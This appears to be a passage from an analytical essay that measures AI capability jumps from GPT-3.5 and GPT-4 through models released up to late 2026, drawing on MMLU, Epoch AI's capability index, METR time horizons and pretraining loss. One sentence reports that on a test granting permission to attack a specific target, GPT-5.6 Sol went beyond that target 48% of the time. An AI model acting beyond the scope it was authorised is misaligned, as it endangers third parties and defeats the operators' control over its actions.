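Taken at face value, these scores show a larger step before GPT-3.5 than after it. OpenAI's public models gained 14 points in the seven weeks between InstructGPT and GPT-3.5, but only 7 points in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the unreleased models from Google and DeepMind scored between InstructGPT and GPT-3.5. None scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though Flan-PaLM, the most likely to have done so, has no score. Including the rival models therefore makes the rise to GPT-3.5 look smoother but doesn't change how the rise to GPT-4 looks.

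On the same data, the best score rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024. A 7-point gain a year after GPT-3.5 is slightly below this rate, so GPT-4 would not have been ahead of the trend by release date. If GPT-4 is dated to August 2022, the gain took less than six months, which puts GPT-4 about five months ahead of the trend. But the range for GPT-3.5 alone covers 18 points, so the true gain could have been much larger or close to zero.

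The frequency of releases can also distort such a trend. If one company publishes a model every month and another saves its improvements for a yearly release, the first will appear to set more records even if both improve at the same speed. In one of its checks, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for every day. This is reasonable for measuring long-term trends, but it can't show whether a company's progress between two releases was steady, because it assumes that it was.

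### The MMLU trend dated two ways

MMLU is more useful for 2022 because most of the major laboratories reported results on it, including for models they kept to themselves. These are the main results before GPT-4:

| Model | Published | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 43.9% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 67.6% |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 69.3% |
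| Flan-PaLM (Google) | October 2022 | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 86.4% |

Of the five models before GPT-4, only GPT-3 was available to the public. Someone who followed the published research in 2022 could therefore see much more progress than someone who used only products.

From GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM, the best score rose by 31.3 points in about 2.4 years, or 13.1 points a year. GPT-4 then added 11.2 points. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 10.3 months, but GPT-4 came out 4.8 months after Flan-PaLM. By release date, GPT-4 was about five and a half months ahead of the trend.

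OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 well before that. The MMLU score comes from the base model, so the months of post-training did not affect it, but OpenAI has not said when it ran the test. On 31 August 2022 the same trend line was at about 73.4%. GPT-4 scored 13 points higher, almost exactly a year's progress.

The delay before release therefore cannot explain why GPT-4 stood out, because the jump roughly doubles if GPT-4 is dated to August, when OpenAI finished training it. While OpenAI worked on the model's safety and usefulness, Google published Flan-PaLM and the rest of the field had half a year to catch up. Publishing the result in August would have surprised other researchers even more.

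For ordinary users, the delay had the opposite effect, making progress look faster than it had been inside OpenAI. They had not seen PaLM or Flan-PaLM, and most had only started using a chatbot in December 2022. OpenAI withheld GPT-4 until they knew ChatGPT well, then released it 104 days after ChatGPT, although the two underlying models were roughly six months apart.

Other laboratories' models, such as Google's PaLM or Flan-PaLM, may also have existed for a few months before they were published. Dating them earlier as well would raise the trend line and reduce GPT-4's lead. The correction is probably smaller for Google's models than for GPT-4, because Google described them in research papers without first turning them into products. The lead would fall back to five and a half months only if Google had held its models for as long as OpenAI held GPT-4.

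The estimate depends on which models define the trend:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Months ahead by release | Months ahead by end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM | 13.1 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Gopher to Flan-PaLM | 17.6 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM answering directly | 11.8 | 10 | 16 |

GPT-4's lead is smallest when the line starts from Gopher, because scores rose unusually fast in early 2022. The last row is the fairest comparison of methods, because GPT-4 gave a single direct answer to each question and Flan-PaLM also answered directly to score 72.2%.

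All these figures probably understate GPT-4's lead, because points become harder to gain as a score approaches 100%. One way to allow for this is to compare the number of right answers per wrong answer, which was 0.78 for GPT-3, 3.0 for Flan-PaLM and 6.4 for GPT-4. The ratio grew by about 76% a year from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM, and at that rate it would have taken almost 16 months to get from Flan-PaLM's level to GPT-4's. GPT-4 was therefore 11 months ahead of the trend when it was released and about 17 months ahead when its training ended. The real ceiling is lower than 100%, since Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

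These trends rest on very few data points. The table lists no record for the 18 months between GPT-3 and Gopher, then four within 11 months, all from Google and DeepMind. AI Impacts would not call this trend robust. But later models support the result. Claude 2 scored 78.5% on MMLU in July 2023, about 8 points below GPT-4, even though Anthropic let it reason before answering. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% that December under the same conditions as GPT-4, and surpassed it only with a method that used 32 attempts per question.

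Forecasters had also expected a score like GPT-4's to take longer. Chung and colleagues listed predictions alongside their results for Flan-PaLM. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the best MMLU score to be 82.7% in June 2023 and 87.6% in June 2024, which implies GPT-4's score in about the spring of 2024. Forecasters on another site, Hypermind, expected only 75.0% by June 2024, which Flan-PaLM had already passed when the paper came out. The Metaculus forecast was a year too late for GPT-4's release but very close for the rest of the field. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% when Anthropic released it at the end of February 2024.

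## Later model releases compared with the GPT-4 step, 2024 to 2026

After GPT-4, OpenAI began releasing smaller updates more often and sold its biggest advances under other names. By the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the public had already seen most of what was new in it. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's models these scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its combined measure of general ability:

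| Model | Release of the version scored | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 113.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |

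### Small updates, then o1

GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper than GPT-4 and accepted longer texts, and GPT-4o could also handle speech. Neither was much more capable than GPT-4. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored less than 3 points higher, well within the margin of error. Meanwhile, rivals caught up. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June 2024. A month later, 16 months after GPT-4's release, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 129.0, so anyone with enough hardware could run a model about as good as GPT-4.

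In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. To train one, a company gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions, and rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. Because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and not on human preferences as in RLHF, the model can learn to try different approaches and correct its own mistakes.

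The o1 models are the strongest candidates for a repeat of the GPT-4 step. From GPT-4o to the full o1, OpenAI's score rose by 13.9 points in seven months, slightly more than the 13.2 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The o1 models were also well ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula. The best earlier score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, and o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that models without this kind of reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, which puts o1-mini more than ten months ahead of the trend. At the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI found when it included models from 2022, o1-mini was about seven months ahead. The full o1 was between 12 and 19 months ahead, depending on which rate is used. GPT-4 was about five and a half months ahead of the MMLU trend at release, but the two benchmarks are different enough that this comparison is only rough.

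The second-longest lead on the index, after GPT-4's, also belonged to o1, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves. The public saw the first such model more than a year later. The RLSlow results were early research, so they don't show that OpenAI had o1 in 2023. GPT-4, by contrast, was a complete model by August 2022.

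Few people outside the field talk about o1 the way they talk about GPT-4. Its advantage was greatest on hard problems in maths, science and programming, and someone who wanted help with an email had little reason to wait for a long chain of thought. OpenAI also split the gain between two releases three months apart and gave the model a name outside the GPT series.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected another step like GPT-4. OpenAI had mainly scaled up pretraining. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says the model added another factor of ten in scale and that OpenAI then "quietly retired" it.

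GPT-4.5's score on the ECI was roughly what one would expect from such a run. It scored 11.4 points higher than the original GPT-4, which had scored 13.2 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The estimated increases in compute were also similar, at ten times for GPT-4.5 and eight times for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was about 2 points above Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning. But it came two years after GPT-4, and some of the gain must have come from better post-training.

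The disappointment makes more sense given the other models available. OpenAI's o1 had scored 5 points higher two months earlier. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, a reasoning model that scored 139.7. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8, had come out three days before GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 therefore never led the index, although it set a record for models of its kind. Less than two months later, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had almost the same score.

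*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides some evidence about the pretraining itself, in the form of losses for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on its own code, much as it had when it forecast GPT-4's loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and about 0.876 for GPT-4.5, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

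| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |

The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. A scaling law predicts that such drops will shrink, but the second drop is much smaller than the first for a similar increase in compute. OpenAI may also have improved its methods more between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the estimate of GPT-3.5's compute is speculative.

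Part of the difference could come from a change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for it. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in four. If the word is a single token, the loss is 1.39. If the tokenizer splits the word in two and the model gives each half a probability of one in two, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the model predicts the word equally well. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer and longer tokens. Without a correction, the published losses would make the models after GPT-4 look worse than they are.

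### Two readings of GPT-5

Many people called GPT-5 incremental when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and its score on the index supports that description. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Its score of 150.0 was also almost equal to the 150.1 expected from the trend that Epoch AI later fitted to reasoning models.

GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than the original GPT-4, which had scored 13.2 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. If OpenAI had released no models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, its customers would have seen a step nearly twice as large as the one in 2023.

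These readings are compatible, because one starts from June 2025 and the other from March 2023. The incremental reading is better for judging whether GPT-5 was a surprise. Even if OpenAI had kept its intermediate models secret, anyone following the field would have known that a model like GPT-5 was possible, because xAI's Grok 4 had reached 146.9 in July 2025 and Google's best model had reached 145.8 in June. In March 2023, no other company had released anything close to GPT-4.

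People who had used only GPT-4o could have seen a bigger change, since GPT-5 scored about 20 points higher. But Epoch AI's score of 150.0 is for GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high. Users saw less of the improvement when GPT-5's router sent their questions to a quicker model.

Epoch AI also compared benchmark scores across the three numbered models and found dramatic gains at both steps. It needed different benchmarks for each step because most tests that GPT-3 did reasonably well on were too easy by 2025. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU and its o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval. Epoch AI deliberately favoured well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled. This choice fairly captures how progress felt at the time, but it almost guarantees a large gain.

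### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, uses a measure that doesn't run out so quickly. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

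Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These times are how long a person would work, and the model may finish much faster.

In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's time horizon is 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's is 25 times as long as GPT-4's. In METR's original measurements, the horizon was about 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and a little over two hours for GPT-5. The horizon therefore grew about ninefold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

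On this measure, progress was about as fast from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though the first gain was larger. The first gain, 36-fold, is 5.2 doublings in about 33 months, or about six and a half months per doubling. The second, 25-fold, is 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or a little over six months per doubling. Epoch AI considers both steps consistent with METR's long-term trend.

METR has since revised its set of tasks, so both ratios could change somewhat if Epoch AI repeated the calculation. The pace has probably increased too. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, and METR's more recent trends are steeper still. Among newer models, the horizon doubles about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in METR's first estimate. At the faster rate, another ninefold gain would take about 11 months.

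The newest models are hard to place on this scale because too few of the tasks are long enough for the best models to fail at them reliably. On the revised tasks, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 6 hours in December 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR then tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put its horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what the tasks could measure.

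### How long a GPT-4-sized gain takes now

The ECI has no such ceiling yet, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 13.2 points, the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, takes about 11 months. The gap is smaller for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Epoch AI scores at 118.2, 8 points below GPT-4. A gain of that size now takes about seven months.

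These gains arrive in small pieces. Thirteen models set or extended the record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks:

| Record holder | Release | ECI | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
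| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

After o1, no model raised the record by more than 3.2 points. None of the thirteen models is more than 1.7 points above the straight line that Epoch AI fitted through them, and 1.7 points is about six weeks of progress on that line. The original GPT-4 is about 3 points above the line for models without reasoning. That line rises more slowly, so 3 points is almost six months of progress.

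OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "a new generation of intelligence", a description that invites comparison with GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the model a score of 166, the highest at the time. Epoch AI had fitted its trend to models released up to June, and extending that trend to mid-September gives 165.8, almost exactly the model's score.

It was still a big improvement on GPT-5, as a comparison of the numbered generations shows:

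| Step | Gain in ECI points | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 | 8 to 13 | Less than 1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 13 |

The first row uses the launch date of gpt-3.5-turbo, 1 March 2023. The underlying GPT-3.5 model was about a year old by then, and Epoch AI scored later versions of it. By points alone, GPT-6 is a larger step from GPT-5 than GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5, but customers had already used GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July and scored 161.1.

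The last part of that step looks larger on some tasks than on others, as it did in 2023. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that success on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, rose from 65.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% with GPT-6 Astra, while the time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40. On another test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks and permission to attack a specific target, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond that target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

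By November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the same trend line had reached about 168, so a model needed to score 2 points more than GPT-6 Astra just to match it.

The size of this acceleration depends on where the comparison starts. The rate more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14, but Epoch AI started the slower trend line at GPT-4, whose unusually high score makes that line flatter. When it included models from 2022, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. In its April 2026 report, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, which it attributed to reasoning models.

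The measures are less independent than they look, because METR's tasks and many of the benchmarks behind the ECI have answers that a program can check, and companies train reasoning models on such problems. Progress on work that is harder to grade, such as writing a good essay, may have sped up less.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest recent parallel to GPT-4's months out of public view is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. It did not release the model generally, but gave access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who were already using it to find and fix bugs. OpenAI had also given selected customers early access to GPT-4, but it kept the model's existence secret, whereas the public knew what Mythos Preview could do before most people could use it.

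The effects may be visible in public records. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

Unlike an exam score, this surge reflects real bugs that somebody had to fix, and its size is hard to explain without AI. But it is not a reliable measure of how much the model improved. Organisations often wait for a fix before they disclose a vulnerability, so June's total probably includes bugs that partners had found over several months. The announcement may also have led companies to search harder, with other models as well as Anthropic's.

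Anthropic made its own estimate of that step, using an internal version of the ECI. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to everyone that same April, was only 1 point above it, so progress in Anthropic's public models alone looked steady.

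Mythos Preview's lead over the whole field was probably smaller, because Anthropic had been slightly behind. Epoch AI scored Opus 4.6 at 155.0 in February 2026, when the trend across all companies was 157.1. The two indexes differ by less than 2 points on models with published scores on both, so scores can be roughly converted between them. If Opus 4.6 was on Anthropic's own trend line, Mythos Preview would have scored about 163 on Epoch AI's index in early April. That is 3 to 4 points above Epoch AI's trend, or about three months ahead of it.

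OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April with a score of 161.7. On this rough conversion, it came within 2 points of Mythos Preview in the same month that Mythos Preview was announced, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days. Mythos Preview's time horizon doesn't suggest a break from the earlier trend either. If time horizons had kept doubling every three and a half months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would have reached about 18 hours by early April, and METR's figure for Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. A larger jump remains possible because METR could not measure anything much longer.

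### What drives the gains now

OpenAI got from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 mostly by pretraining with much more compute. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's published losses that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. On this reading, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's figures in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. As Faisal reports, Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

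| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 score 22 points apart despite having almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores well below o1 and o3. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its ability but no maximum. The scaling law that predicted GPT-4's loss so well would not have predicted o1's ability.

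Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the slower rate and about six months at the faster one. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would have fallen by about 0.12 by November. OpenAI therefore appears to have improved pretraining more within a single year, over several releases from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

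This finding is less certain than the ECI trend. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted using only a small amount of test data. Anthropic's curve cannot resolve this, because each company measures loss on its own data and only the shapes are comparable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining had kept improving while reinforcement learning got the attention. He would still like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

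Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute, after more than three years, whereas OpenAI increased compute an estimated eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than half as much as GPT-4.5. Yet even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model released in February, scored 14 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI.

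Outside estimates had generally been too high. An earlier hint of this was a message from Anthropic, reported by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

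Kaplan attributes recent growth in ability mainly to algorithmic progress, which means getting the same ability from less compute through better training methods, model designs and data. These gains multiply with increases in compute. Suppose, hypothetically, that methods improve threefold a year. After three and a half years, each operation achieves as much as about 47 did at the start. A company that also uses five times as much compute then trains a model that would have needed about 230 times the original compute with the old methods. Someone who tracked only compute would see the fivefold increase and expect little improvement.

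That makes the next step harder to forecast from outside than GPT-4 was. Outsiders can learn something about compute from satellite images of data centres and from chip sales, but they can't detect a better training method that way. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to try out new methods. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, the same as the EU's.

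McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Research as a whole speeds up by less than engineering does, since experiments still need compute and time to run.

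Anthropic and OpenAI again have models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model is well above Claude Fable 5.2 in general ability. OpenAI's loss chart also ends with an unreleased model. In 2022, outsiders had no comparable chart of OpenAI's progress towards GPT-4.

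Outsiders still cannot check the most important explanation for the current pace, which is that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how large this effect was at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.
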